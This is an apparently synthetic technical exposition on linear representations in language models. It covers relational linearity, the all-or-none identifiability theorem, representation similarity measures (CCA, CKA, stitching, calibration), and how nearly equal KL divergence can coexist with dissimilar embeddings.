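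The central property in *All or None* is *relational linearity*, an idea that goes back to Paccanaro and Hinton (2001). Let $s$ be a text, $q$ a question, and $sq$ the text followed by the question. A model linearly represents $q$ if one matrix $Q$ and one vector $c$ satisfy

$$f(sq)=Q f(s)+c\qquad\text{for all texts }s.$$

For example, let $s$ be "All roads lead to Rome" and $q$ be "What is the written language?" The vector $f(s)$ predicts the token after "Rome". If the property holds, an affine map turns $f(s)$ into the vector that predicts "English", and the same map works for every other text.

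Usually only a few answers matter, so the definition requires equality only within a subspace $\Gamma$ of the span of the shifted unembeddings, chosen to contain the differences between those answers. For every $\gamma$ in $\Gamma$,

$$\gamma\cdot f(sq)=(Q^\top\gamma)\cdot f(s)+\gamma\cdot c.$$

*Linear probing* follows directly. Let $q$ be "Is the text written in English?" and let $\gamma=g(\text{yes})-g(\text{no})$. The left side is the log ratio of the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" after the question, and the right side is a linear classifier applied to the text alone. With several possible answers, a softmax classifier with weights $Q^\top g(y)$ and biases $c\cdot g(y)$ exactly reproduces the model's relative probabilities for them. These classifiers predict the model's answer even when it is wrong, whereas ordinary probes are trained to predict the correct answer.

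The *linear subspace* property covers the case where $Q^\top\gamma$ is a difference between unembeddings, such as $g(\text{Rome})-g(\text{Roma})$. The log-odds of "Rome" over "Roma" right after the text could then match, up to a constant, the log-odds of "English" over "Italian" when the text is followed by a question about its language.

*Linear steering* means adding a vector $v$ to $f(s)$ to change the answer to one question without changing the answers to others. This changes the left side of the equation above by $(Q^\top\gamma)\cdot v$. So $v$ must be perpendicular to every direction $Q^\top\gamma$ for the other questions, but not to every direction for the target question. Such a $v$ exists exactly when at least one of the target question's directions lies outside the span of the other questions' directions.

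Marconato and colleagues require only that the target's directions don't all lie in the union of the others' subspaces, which is too weak. Suppose one question depends on coordinate 1 of $f(s)$, another depends on coordinate 2, and the target depends on the sum of the two coordinates. The target's direction is in neither of the other two subspaces, but any $v$ that leaves both coordinates unchanged also leaves their sum unchanged.

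This definition describes what the affine map would predict. A standard transformer doesn't use a token's final embedding when it processes later tokens, so adding $v$ to $f(s)$ affects only the next token. It might change "throne" to the Italian "trono" after "The king sits on the". To influence an answer several tokens later, researchers have to intervene in earlier layers.

### The all-or-none theorem

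For two diverse models of equal width, the argument takes one line. Substituting $f=Af'$ into the definition of relational linearity and multiplying by $A^{-1}$ gives

$$f'(sq)=\big(A^{-1}QA\big)f'(s)+A^{-1}c.$$

The second model therefore represents the same question linearly, with a different matrix.

The general theorem covers models of any width. Let $\Gamma_q$ be the set of all vectors $Q^\top\gamma$ with $\gamma$ in $\Gamma$, which are the directions of $f(s)$ that determine the answer. If $\Gamma$ lies in $\mathcal N$ and $\Gamma_q$ lies in $\mathcal M$, then every model with the same probabilities also represents $q$ linearly, on the subspace that corresponds to $\Gamma$. Probing and the linear subspace property therefore carry over to these models too. Both conditions hold in a diverse model because $\mathcal M$ and $\mathcal N$ are the whole space.

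The conditions work because they let us express the property without vectors. Each $\gamma$ is a combination of shifted unembeddings, so $\gamma\cdot f(sq)$ is a weighted sum of log ratios after the question. The projection of $f(s)$ onto $\mathcal M$ is a linear function of the log ratios before the question. The property therefore means that certain weighted sums of log ratios after the question equal weighted sums of log ratios before it, plus a constant. Whether this holds depends only on the distribution.

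The theorem can fail if $\Gamma_q$ extends outside $\mathcal M$. In the width-3 model, the second coordinate of an embedding affects no logit. Suppose that for some question, the log ratio of "cat" to "the" after $sq$ always equals the second coordinate of $f(s)$. The model then represents the question linearly. Cubing the second coordinate of every embedding doesn't change the probabilities, but the log ratio now equals the cube root of that coordinate, which no affine map can compute across many texts. Marconato and colleagues build a similar counterexample with squares.

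The theorem also assumes exactly equal probabilities. Nielsen and colleagues found that a student close to its teacher in KL divergence can still lose the teacher's linear concepts.

### Probes and steering vectors transform differently

Two equivalent models can share a feature but describe it with different vectors. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that probe weights and steering vectors change differently between such models. If $f=Af'$, a steering vector $v'$ becomes $Av'$, while probe weights $w'$ become $A^{-\top}w'$. They prove that, without a chosen inner product, no general rule converts one kind of vector into the other consistently across all invertible maps.

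In the first three-token toy model, the probe $(1,-1)$ measures the logit of "cat" minus the logit of "dog". Adding $(1,-1)$ to an embedding as a steering vector raises the "cat" logit by 1 and lowers the "dog" logit by 1. In the second model, the same probe has weights $(0.5,-1.5)$, and adding them raises "cat" by 1 but lowers "dog" by 1.5. Steering with probe weights would therefore give different results in two models with identical predictions. Subtracting the mean embedding of one group of texts from that of another avoids the problem, because the difference transforms as a steering vector should.

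### A test on two language models

In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) tested relational linearity on Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Gemma 2 with 2 billion. They used four datasets of 8,000 to 10,000 sentences, labelled by language, tense, subjectivity or truth. For each sentence, they gave the model an instruction with a list of allowed answers and recorded its probabilities for those answers. They then trained a linear softmax probe to predict these probabilities from the model's vector for the sentence alone. As a control, they trained the same probe on shuffled vectors.

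For tense, the KL divergence between the last-layer probes' predictions and the model's answers was about 0.02 for Llama and about 0.23 for Gemma. In the middle layers, the probes recovered both models' most likely answers on tense and truth with F1 scores of about 0.9 or higher (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). For language, the F1 score was 0.98 for Llama but 0.62 for Gemma.

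Llama judged subjectivity worse than a baseline that always gives the most common label, but the probe recovered Llama's answers, whether or not they were correct, with an F1 of 0.88. Gemma gave almost the same probabilities for every sentence. A constant answer trivially satisfies the definition, with $Q=0$, so Valer and colleagues introduced a score to detect such cases.

An older method, which estimates $Q$ from the network's derivatives, missed much of the linearity that the trained probe found, so failing to find a linear map is weak evidence that none exists.

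The gap between Llama and Gemma is consistent with the theorem, because the two models' predictions differ. On the language task, for example, Llama's own F1 was 0.97 and Gemma's was 0.59. Valer and colleagues tested each model separately. A direct test of "all or none" would compare models with nearly equal predictions.

### Why linear features arise

The theorem would hold even if no language model had linear features. It also applies to meaningless strings, since Marconato and colleagues note that the differences between the unembeddings of random strings could be parallel too. They aim to explain why linear features are so widespread across models, and leave open why these features arise at all. Their result narrows that question, because any explanation of linear features in a diverse model must account for a regularity in the model's predictions.

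One source of parallel differences could be the structure of text. Suppose that in any given context, the choice between "easy" and "lucky" is independent of the choice between the plain form and the superlative. Then the ratio of the probabilities of "easiest" and "easy" equals the ratio for "luckiest" and "lucky". A diverse model that learns these probabilities must have parallel differences with $\beta=1$. This independence holds only roughly in English, as the idiom "thank your lucky stars" shows.

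*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2024) defines a concept through pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen". Lee and colleagues describe their main theoretical result as unifying three senses of linearity, namely parallel differences, probing and steering. The unification depends on a special inner product that links probes to steering vectors. A general linear map breaks this link. The result explains why the three properties occur together, but not why they occur in the first place.

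Park, Choe and Veitch also found that directions for concepts that can vary independently were nearly perpendicular under this inner product. Later work weakened that evidence by showing that random directions in high-dimensional spaces are nearly perpendicular anyway.

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, by Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), assumes that hidden concepts generate the text and argues that training a softmax with cross-entropy favours linear representations of them. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) also starts from hidden concepts, and uses the matrix from its identifiability theorem to explain both concept directions and linear probes. These accounts explain more than the all-or-none theorem but need hard-to-check assumptions about how people produce text. As Lee and colleagues stress, the theories of Park, Jiang and their co-authors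 also apply only to the last layer, while much of the evidence for linear features comes from the middle of the network.

Some evidence suggests that linear features depend on the training data. Merullo and colleagues (2025) studied GPT-J and OLMo and found linear representations for relations whose terms often appear together, such as country and capital, but none for rarer pairings such as company and chief executive. Similar training data could also give different models similar features, and *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that linear maps connect the representations of such models.

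### Circles and other shapes

Some features are not single directions. Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. Other researchers have found numbers arranged along a spiral, and a recurrent network that stores a token's position in concentric layers. These cases refute the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, that every feature is a direction. Plenty of evidence supports the weak form, that some features are directions, but Lee and colleagues question whether such a loose claim counts as a hypothesis.

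A circle lies in a plane, and Yao and colleagues observe that invertible linear maps preserve planes as well as lines. If the days of the week lie on a circle in the last layer of one diverse model, they lie in the same order on an ellipse in every equivalent model of the same width. Linear identifiability therefore covers curved features too, up to stretching and shearing. However, Engels and colleagues found their circles in intermediate layers, where the theorem does not apply.

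### Why do plots show parallel lines?

Parallelism seems to contradict a hypothesis that Marconato and colleagues consider, that researchers should see in model after model only the properties that all equivalent models share. They compare this hypothesis to the principle in physics that laws should not depend on the choice of coordinates. The theory guarantees parallelism only within $\mathcal N$, but plots of whole vectors along their first few principal components have shown parallel lines since 2013. Large distortions outside $\mathcal M$ and $\mathcal N$ would hide such lines.

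If trained language models are diverse, as their large vocabularies suggest, the theory guarantees full parallelism. But diversity doesn't explain why the concept shows up in the plot. As Yao and colleagues note, ranking directions by variance requires an inner product. A general linear map does not preserve inner products. For example, multiplying one coordinate of every unembedding in a diverse model by 1,000 and dividing the same coordinate of every embedding by 1,000 leaves the probabilities unchanged and keeps parallel differences parallel. But a plot of the unembeddings along their first principal component would then show little except that coordinate, which may have nothing to do with the concept.

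Something must therefore favour models whose directions of greatest variance correspond to recognisable concepts, perhaps the bias in architecture or training that Marconato and colleagues suggest. Normalisation is probably part of the explanation for current language models, since it can restrict the map between equivalent models to a rotation or reflection, under which their principal components match. Equivalent models can then produce the same plot, but this doesn't explain why the plot shows a concept. Normalisation also can't explain the plots from 2013, because those word vectors came from models without a normalisation layer.

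## How linear agreement is measured: CCA, CKA and model stitching

Separately trained models never make exactly equal predictions, so researchers measure how close their embeddings come to the linear relation in the theorem. They run both models on the same $n$ inputs and collect the embeddings in two tables, $F$ and $F'$, with one row per input and one column per coordinate. Most methods then centre the tables by subtracting each column's mean.

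The theorem is proved, so no score can refute it. A low score can show that two models fail the theorem's conditions, but only if the measure gives every linearly equivalent pair a perfect score, which some of the most popular measures don't do.

### Fitting a linear map

Linear regression is the most direct test. Fit each coordinate of the first model's embeddings as a weighted sum of the second model's coordinates, and report the fraction of variance that the fit explains:

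$$R^2=1-\frac{\min_B\|F-F'B\|^2}{\|F\|^2}$$

Here $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. Applying an invertible linear map to $F'$ doesn't change the score, because $B$ can undo it. But stretching $F$ changes an imperfect score, because errors in the stretched direction then count for more. The score also depends on which model predicts which. If a wide model's embeddings contain everything in a narrow model's and more, the wide embeddings predict the narrow ones perfectly, but the narrow ones can't perfectly predict the wide ones. A perfect fit in both directions means that an invertible linear map relates the two sets of embeddings.

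*Canonical correlation analysis* (CCA) treats the two models symmetrically. It finds a weighted sum of the first model's coordinates and a weighted sum of the second's whose correlation, $\rho_1$, is as high as possible. It then finds the next most correlated pair, uncorrelated with the sums already found, and continues through all $m$ dimensions. *Mean CCA* is the average of $\rho_1,\dots,\rho_m$.

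The same numbers come from a matrix formula. Let $\Sigma$ and $\Sigma'$ be the covariance matrices of the two models' embeddings, and $\Sigma_{ff'}$ the matrix of covariances between them. The $\rho_i$ are the singular values of

$$\Sigma^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_{ff'}\,\Sigma'^{-1/2}.$$

The two outer factors *whiten* the embeddings, which makes each model's coordinates uncorrelated with variance 1. After whitening, equivalent models differ by at most a rotation or reflection, which doesn't affect singular values. Mean CCA is therefore 1 exactly when the embeddings agree up to an invertible linear map and an added constant. It ignores the constant even though adding a constant to every embedding usually changes the predictions, so Nielsen and colleagues also use a version of CCA without centring in their 2026 proofs.

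Plain CCA gives every direction equal weight, including those that are mostly noise. Roeder and colleagues warn that this noise can produce spuriously high correlations. They use *singular vector CCA* (SVCCA), which applies principal component analysis to each table, keeps the leading directions, and runs CCA on those.

A linear map can change which directions have the most variance. As *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) notes, SVCCA therefore loses plain CCA's invariance. Suppose one model's embeddings vary equally in 100 uncorrelated directions, and an equivalent model has the same embeddings with one coordinate multiplied by 100. That coordinate now holds 99.02% of the variance. A common rule is to keep enough directions to cover 99% of the variance, which means 99 directions in the first model but only one in the second. SVCCA then ignores the second model's other 99 directions, even if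 they determine most of its predictions.

### Comparing distances and neighbours

Other measures ask for more than a linear relation. *Procrustes distance* is the mismatch that remains after the best rotation or reflection:

$$\min_{Q^\top Q=I}\|F-F'Q\|$$

If you first scale both tables to the same overall size, uniform scaling doesn't affect the measure either. You can then express the match as an overlap, the sum of the singular values of $F^\top F'$ divided by $\|F\|\,\|F'\|$, which equals 1 for a perfect match.

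*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) avoids fitting a map at all. For each model, take the inner product of every pair of inputs' embeddings, which gives an $n\times n$ table. Linear CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, treated as long vectors. It simplifies to

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\|F^\top F'\|^2}{\|F^\top F\|\;\|F'^\top F'\|}.$$

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues proposed CKA for comparing networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), though statisticians had known the linear version since 1976 as the RV coefficient. Rotating a representation leaves linear CKA unchanged because rotations preserve inner products, and so does scaling it uniformly, because the scale factor cancels in the fraction. Stretching a representation along one direction can change the score. Representational similarity analysis, a related method from neuroscience, ranks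 all pairs of inputs by how dissimilar they are in each model and correlates the two rankings.

The *mutual nearest neighbours* score uses only local information. It is the fraction of an input's nearest neighbours (say, the nearest ten) that the two models share, averaged over all inputs. Any map that preserves each input's neighbours gives a perfect score, even if the map is nonlinear. If you bend a long, thin strip of points into a gentle arc, every point can keep its neighbours, although no linear map straightens the arc. But a linear map can change the neighbours, as in the earlier three-context example, where the nearest neighbour of $x_1$ changed.

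### Equal predictions, different scores

Suppose a model's embeddings are white, meaning that their $m$ coordinates are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. We can build a second model by multiplying the first coordinate of every embedding by 10 and dividing the first coordinate of every unembedding by 10. The inner products $f(x)\cdot g(y)$ don't change, so the two models make identical predictions.

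The matrix $\Sigma_{ff'}$ is diagonal, with entries $10,1,\dots,1$, and the second model's covariance matrix has entries $100,1,\dots,1$. With unlimited inputs, linear CKA is therefore

$$\frac{100+(m-1)}{\sqrt{m}\,\sqrt{10{,}000+(m-1)}}=\frac{m+99}{\sqrt{m(m+9{,}999)}}.$$

| Measure | $m=2$ | $m=100$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 1 | 1 |
| Regression $R^2$, either direction | 1 | 1 |
| Procrustes overlap | 0.77 | 0.77 |
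| Linear CKA | 0.71 | 0.20 |

At $m=768$, the width of the smallest GPT-2, CKA is 0.30. A researcher who looked only at CKA could easily conclude that these models had learned different things.

Equivalent models can score even lower. If $m=2$ and one model's coordinates have standard deviations 10 and 1 while the other's have 1 and 10, linear CKA is 0.02, and it approaches zero as the ratio between the standard deviations grows. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that networks can compute the same function and align exactly, under its own definition of alignment, without a linear CKA near 1. Duplicating a feature is enough to change the score, because the copy gives that feature extra weight.

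Linear CKA can also make the opposite error and be high when most of the two representations are unrelated. Suppose two models of width 100 share one coordinate with standard deviation 10, while their other 99 coordinates have standard deviation 1 and are unrelated. Linear CKA is 0.99 and mean CCA is 0.01. Kornblith and colleagues show that CKA can be rewritten as a version of CCA that weights each pair of directions by the variance along both, so one high-variance direction can determine almost the entire score.

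A CKA of exactly 1 confirms the theorem's prediction, because it means the centred embeddings differ only by a rotation or reflection and uniform scaling. A low CKA refutes the prediction only if something else rules out maps that stretch some directions more than others. Normalisation can do this by restricting the map to a rotation or reflection. CKA, Procrustes distance and nearest neighbours are then all valid tests, as long as they compare the vectors before the learned gain is applied.

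### Should a measure ignore stretching?

Kornblith and colleagues argue that a similarity measure should ignore only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling, although they accept that a layer can compensate for any invertible linear map of its inputs by adjusting its weights. Their main reason is that training is sensitive to scale. Even in a linear model, gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which the inputs vary most, so if training stops early, the solution depends on how the inputs were scaled. Rotating the inputs makes no difference to training a linear model.

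They also argue that scale carries information. Networks trained from different random starts have similar leading principal components, and therefore similar distances between inputs. Those distances are useful in tasks such as image style transfer. A measure that ignores stretching gives the same score whether two networks match only in their largest principal components or only in their smallest.

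Their main test used ten image networks with the same architecture but different random starts. A good measure should match each hidden layer of one network to the corresponding layer of another as the most similar. Linear CKA did so 99.3% of the time, regression 45.4% and mean CCA 1.4%, which is worse than guessing. In transformers, whose layers all have the same width, every measure passed a similar test. This suggests that differences in width caused much of CCA's failure.

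*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) repeats a further objection to ignoring invertible linear maps, which is that batch normalisation applies such a map and changes how a network behaves. Batch normalisation changes behaviour when the later weights aren't adjusted to compensate. The objection doesn't apply to the maps in the theorem, because the theorem pairs every change to the embeddings with a compensating change to the unembeddings.

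Nielsen and colleagues start from a remark by Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak that a measure should ignore operations that leave a representation's quality unchanged, though it is not always clear which operations those are. One answer, from identifiability theory, is the operations that leave the model's probabilities unchanged. In the worked case, these include multiplying a coordinate by 10. This answer isn't right for every purpose, and Nielsen and colleagues don't claim it is. You need a measure that ignores stretching to find out whether a linear probe has a counterpart in another model, but one that detects stretching to find out whether two models would return the same search results.

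The arguments about training explain why CKA might be high in practice, because they give reasons to expect two runs to end up with similar scales. Equal predictions don't imply similar scales, so this is an additional claim about gradient descent.

### Model stitching

Stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation. Lenc and Vedaldi introduced it for image networks, and Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak revived it in 2021 as a way to compare representations. Researchers connect the lower layers of one trained network to the upper layers of another through a small map, usually linear or affine, and train only that map on the original task. If the combined network performs about as well as the originals, the representations are compatible in at least this sense.

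Applying an invertible linear map to the lower network's output doesn't change how well a linear stitch can perform, because the trained map can undo it. Directions that the upper network doesn't use have no effect either. They do affect mean CCA, which can therefore give a low score to non-diverse models with identical predictions, unless you first project their embeddings onto the directions that affect the predictions.

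The theorem's own setting is a stitch at the last layer, where the "upper network" is just the first model's unembeddings and the lower one supplies $f'(x)$. If the models are linearly equivalent, the stitching map $S=A$ reproduces their predictions exactly. But success doesn't imply equivalence. The stitched log ratios are

$$\big(Sf'(x)\big)\cdot\tilde g(y)=f'(x)\cdot\big(S^\top\tilde g(y)\big).$$

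For two ten-class classifiers of width 512, if the first model's nine nonzero shifted unembeddings are linearly independent, some matrix $S$ satisfies $S^\top\tilde g(y)=\tilde g'(y)$ for all ten classes. The stitched network then reproduces the second model's predictions, however different the two models' embeddings are. Stitching can then fail only through poor training, so its success is no evidence that the embeddings have similar content.

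The test is much harder to pass with a language model, because one $S$ must work for the whole vocabulary. Even so, a stitched model can match the original model's accuracy while getting the other probabilities wrong, because accuracy depends only on the top answer. In earlier layers, a flexible stitching map may also learn part of the task itself.

For the last layer, with plenty of inputs and diverse models, the measures compare as follows. "Linear map" here allows an added constant.

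| Measure | Perfect for every linearly equivalent pair? | What a perfect score implies |
|---|---|---|
| Regression in both directions | yes | an invertible linear map |
| Mean CCA | yes | an invertible linear map |
| SVCCA | no | a linear relation among the directions kept |
| Procrustes distance, linear CKA | no | a rotation or reflection, possibly with uniform scaling |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | no | the same neighbours, possibly without a linear map |
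| Linear stitching | yes | a usable representation, possibly without a linear map between embeddings |

### Too few inputs

Measures that are invariant to linear maps become useless when there are too few inputs. For example, two unrelated models of width 768 have a mean CCA of 1 on 768 inputs, because a linear map can always fit that few vectors exactly. Kornblith and colleagues prove that the score from any measure with this invariance doesn't depend on what a representation contains if the representation has at least as many dimensions as there are inputs and its vectors are linearly independent.

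CCA can still find high correlations by chance when there are somewhat more inputs than dimensions. If you match the $n$ inputs of two models of width $m$ at random, the average *squared* canonical correlation is $m/(n-1)$. For $m=768$ and 2,000 inputs, that is 0.38, and mean CCA is higher still. Bringing the average squared correlation down to 0.01 takes about 77,000 inputs. Regression has the same weakness, but there you can fit the map on some inputs and test it on others.

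CKA remains meaningful with fewer inputs than dimensions, which was part of its appeal, but it also has a positive baseline, meaning that unrelated representations score above zero. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that this baseline grows roughly in proportion to $m/n$, the ratio of dimensions to inputs, when $n$ is large. For unrelated vectors spread evenly over 1,024 dimensions, 1,024 inputs give a linear CKA of about 0.5. Wider models can therefore appear more alike simply because they are wider. The baseline for mutual nearest neighbours doesn't depend on width. With ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, it is $10/1{,}023$, or about 1%.

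### Scoring embeddings and unembeddings together

Two models can have perfect mean CCA scores for both their embeddings and their unembeddings and still make different predictions, as Nielsen and colleagues point out in their 2026 paper. In the toy case with three tokens, suppose a second model has the same embeddings but the opposite sign on every unembedding. Both scores are 1, because reversing signs is an invertible linear map. But for $x_1$ the logits of "cat", "dog" and "the" change from 1, 2 and 0 to −1, −2 and 0, so the most likely token changes from "dog" to "the". Computing the scores separately doesn't test whether the map between embeddings is compatible with the map between unembeddings.

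Nielsen and colleagues propose a joint measure that uses both the representations and the unembeddings. For a reference output and $m$ others, they compute $A=L^{-\top}L'^\top$ from the unembeddings, as in the proof of the theorem. They average the squared distance between $f(x)$ and $Af'(x)$ over inputs and over every possible choice of outputs, then take the square root. If every choice gives an invertible $L$ in both models, the result is zero exactly when the two models make the same predictions.

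The measure has practical drawbacks. With 33 classes and $m=10$, as in one of their experiments, there are 2.1 billion choices to average over. Values above zero also depend on the first model's coordinates, since stretching its embeddings stretches the errors, so it is hard to say what counts as a large value.

Their 2025 paper instead compares the log ratios $L^\top f(x)$ and $L'^\top f'(x)$ for $m$ chosen outputs. It rescales each log ratio to variance 1, averages the singular values of the covariance matrix between the two models, and subtracts the average from 1 to get a dissimilarity. Linear equivalence leaves log ratios unchanged, so the measure needs no separate correction for $A$. However, the rescaling hides some differences in predictions. If one model's logits are all twice the other's, the dissimilarity is still zero.

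### Calibrating a score against chance

Gröger and colleagues correct for inflated baselines with a permutation test that works for any bounded score. They shuffle the pairing between the two models' inputs and measure the score that remains.

1. Compute the score $s$ with the inputs correctly matched.
2. Shuffle the rows of one table, so that the embedding of a photograph of a dog, for example, might sit opposite the other model's embedding of a bridge. Compute the score again, and repeat with 200 random shuffles.
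3. Sort all 201 scores, including $s$, and take the 191st smallest as the threshold $\tau$. If the models are unrelated, $s$ exceeds $\tau$ at most 5% of the time.
4. Report the calibrated score $\max\big(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\big)$, which is 0 at or below the threshold and 1 for a perfect match above it.

A raw CKA of 0.60 becomes 0.17 if the threshold is 0.52, but 0.58 if the threshold is 0.05. Shuffling preserves the width and spread of each model's embeddings, so width and spread affect the threshold as well as the score.

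Searching for the best match between layers creates another bias. Two models with 30 layers each have 900 pairs of layers, and the highest of 900 chance scores is usually well above the average. Gröger and colleagues apply the same shuffle to every layer of one model, record the highest score over all pairs, and repeat this with other shuffles to set the threshold from these maxima. In their simulations, calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum still inflated the result.

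Calibration can't make up for having too few inputs. When there are no more inputs than dimensions, mean CCA is typically 1 for every shuffle, so the calibrated score is 0 even for two linearly equivalent models. Calibration also doesn't change which maps a measure is invariant to. In the worked case with $m=100$, linear CKA stays near 0.20 however many inputs there are.

The method also assumes that the inputs are interchangeable if the models are unrelated. This assumption fails for successive video frames, because neighbouring frames resemble each other in almost any representation. For such data, Gröger and colleagues recommend using only shuffles that preserve the grouping.

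## Nearly equal predictions do not guarantee similar representations

The linear identifiability theorem assumes that two models give exactly equal probabilities. Nielsen and colleagues (2025) prove that nearly equal probabilities are not enough when closeness is measured by KL divergence. However small the divergence is required to be, some pair of models meets the requirement even though no linear map relates their embeddings, even roughly.

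### Swapping two labels

An image classifier with $m=2$ and four equally common labels gives a simple example of the construction. Every photograph's embedding has length 1 and depends only on the photograph's label. Each label's unembedding points in the same direction as the embeddings of its photographs, but has length $\rho$. In a second model, the unembeddings of "truck" and "ship" are swapped, and so are the embeddings of their photographs.

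| Photographs of | Embedding, first model | Embedding, second model |
|---|---|---|
| cats | $(1,0)$ | $(1,0)$ |
| dogs | $(0,1)$ | $(0,1)$ |
| trucks | $(-1,0)$ | $(0,-1)$ |
| ships | $(0,-1)$ | $(-1,0)$ |

No linear map takes the first model's representations to the second's. Such a map would have to leave cats and dogs fixed, and therefore every point of the plane, but trucks are at different points in the two models. Adding a constant doesn't help, because the map would still preserve midpoints, and the midpoint between cats and trucks is also the midpoint between dogs and ships only in the first model. Mean CCA is 0.5, because the sum of the two coordinates, which separates animals from vehicles, is the same in both models, while their difference is uncorrelated between the models.

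Now compare the predictions. For a photograph of a cat, both models give "cat" the logit $\rho$ and "dog" the logit 0. The first model gives "ship" 0 and "truck" $-\rho$, and the second does the reverse. The KL divergence comes out the same for every photograph:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\frac{\rho\,(e^{\rho}-1)}{(e^{\rho}+1)^2}.$$

| $\rho$ | Probability of the correct label, both models | KL divergence | Mean CCA |
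|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.987 | 0.033 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.00045 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.999999996 | 0.00000004 | 0.5 |

Lengthening the unembeddings drives the divergence towards zero without changing the embeddings. Both models satisfy the diversity condition throughout, so having too few labels can't explain why their representations differ.

The theorem holds for any $m\ge2$ and any $k\ge m+1$. All unembeddings have length $\rho$, and each embedding makes a smaller angle with one label's unembedding than with any other. The second model rearranges the unembeddings and moves the embeddings with them, so that each embedding keeps its length and its angle to that label's unembedding.

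### Why KL divergence misses the difference

At $\rho=10$, the first model makes "ship" about 22,000 times as likely as "truck" for a photograph of a cat, and the second makes "truck" 22,000 times as likely as "ship". This is a huge disagreement, but both models give both labels very low probability. KL divergence multiplies each difference in log probability by the probability of the output. For "ship", the difference is 10 and the first model's probability is 0.000045, so the contribution is 0.00045. As $\rho$ grows, the difference grows in proportion, but the probability shrinks like $e^{-\rho}$, so the contribution tends to zero.

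The proof of linear identifiability does not weight outputs by their probability. It recovers $f(x)$ from the log ratios of $m$ outputs, and a log ratio between two improbable outputs counts as much as one between two probable outputs. The relative probabilities a model assigns to improbable outputs can therefore determine much of its representation's geometry while hardly affecting its KL divergence from another model.

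Nielsen and colleagues show that the divergence vanishes for each input, and conclude that the average vanishes too. That conclusion requires that few inputs lie near the border between two labels. Suppose some photographs of dogs lie almost on the border with "truck" in the first model, which therefore gives "truck" a probability of nearly one half. In the second model the same photographs lie next to "ship", and "truck" gets a probability of almost zero. If embeddings are spread evenly across the border, the fraction of photographs close enough to it to be uncertain shrinks in proportion to $1/\rho$, while the divergence on each grows in proportion to $\rho$, so the average approaches a positive value. The construction works if there are gaps between the clusters, as in the example. Two models with a very small KL divergence must still agree on which outputs compete with each other.

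### The same loss with different embeddings

The result has a corollary for training on datasets where every input has exactly one correct label, as in most image classification. The label entropy is then zero, so a model's cross-entropy equals its KL divergence from the true label distribution, and lengthening the model's unembeddings can bring it arbitrarily close to zero. Nielsen and colleagues show that two models can both approach zero this way while their embeddings stay far from linearly related.

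In the four-label case, the two losses are exactly equal at every $\rho$ (for example, 0.000091 at $\rho=10$), so measuring the loss, however precisely, wouldn't show which arrangement a training run had found. Penalising long vectors wouldn't favour either arrangement, because the construction gives both models vectors of the same lengths.

For text the corollary doesn't apply directly, because the entropy is positive. The underlying theorem about KL divergence still does.

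### A simulation and a trained pair

Nielsen and colleagues also simulated the construction in two dimensions. They spaced the unembeddings evenly around a circle, sampled embeddings close to their label's direction, and permuted the labels to make a second model. As the length of the unembeddings rose from 3 to 18, KL divergence fell from 0.8866 to 0.0001, while mean CCA never exceeded 0.001. From length 9 onwards, each increase of 3 divided the KL divergence by roughly seven.

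Five labels are enough to produce such a low score, even when both models put them on the same circle. In one model, the labels sit at five evenly spaced positions numbered 0 to 4. The other model puts the label from position $j$ at position $2j$ modulo 5, so joining the labels in their original order draws a five-pointed star instead of a pentagon. If each label's embeddings sit at a single point and the labels are equally common, mean CCA between the two models is exactly zero.

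Training can produce such permutations. Nielsen and colleagues trained ten ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 from different random starts, restricting the embeddings to two dimensions. Each label's embeddings formed a cluster, and some clusters changed places between runs. "Truck" lay between "automobile" and "ship" in one run, and between "automobile" and "horse" in another. These two models had nearly the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but a mean CCA of only 0.55.

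This pair is good evidence for the mechanism, but it doesn't show what happens when predictions are nearly equal. The KL divergence between the two models was 1.13 in one direction and 1.12 in the other, higher than in the simulation at its shortest length. The models had similar losses, so they were about equally good, but they made different predictions.

"Cat" was next to "dog" in all ten runs, and so was "automobile" next to "truck". "Airplane" was next to "bird" in only five, and in four of the others "frog" came between them. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that separating labels with very similar images would hurt performance, while several placements of the other labels work equally well. This fits the argument about borders, since a model that put "cat" and "dog" far apart would do worse on photographs that could be either.

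The two-dimensional embeddings are also unusual because the ten labels must be arranged in some order around a circle, with only two neighbours each. In an ordinary ResNet-18, neural collapse can instead place all ten clusters equally far apart. Permuting the labels then only rotates or reflects the embeddings, so the construction no longer produces dissimilar ones.

### Rare inputs

The average KL divergence gives little weight to rare inputs as well as to rare outputs. *Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization* (Reizinger et al., 2024) studies differences on rare inputs that barely affect this average. It calls a property of a distribution $p$ *$\varepsilon$-non-identifiable* if some distribution $q$ with $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)\le\varepsilon$ lacks it.

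Their example is in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. They start from a theoretical model of text in which this ability provably arises once the prompt contains enough examples. For any $\varepsilon$ and any sufficiently long prompt, they construct a distribution within $\varepsilon$ of the original that gives the wrong answer to that prompt. This is possible because any particular long prompt is so improbable that changing the answer to it adds almost nothing to the distance between the two distributions.

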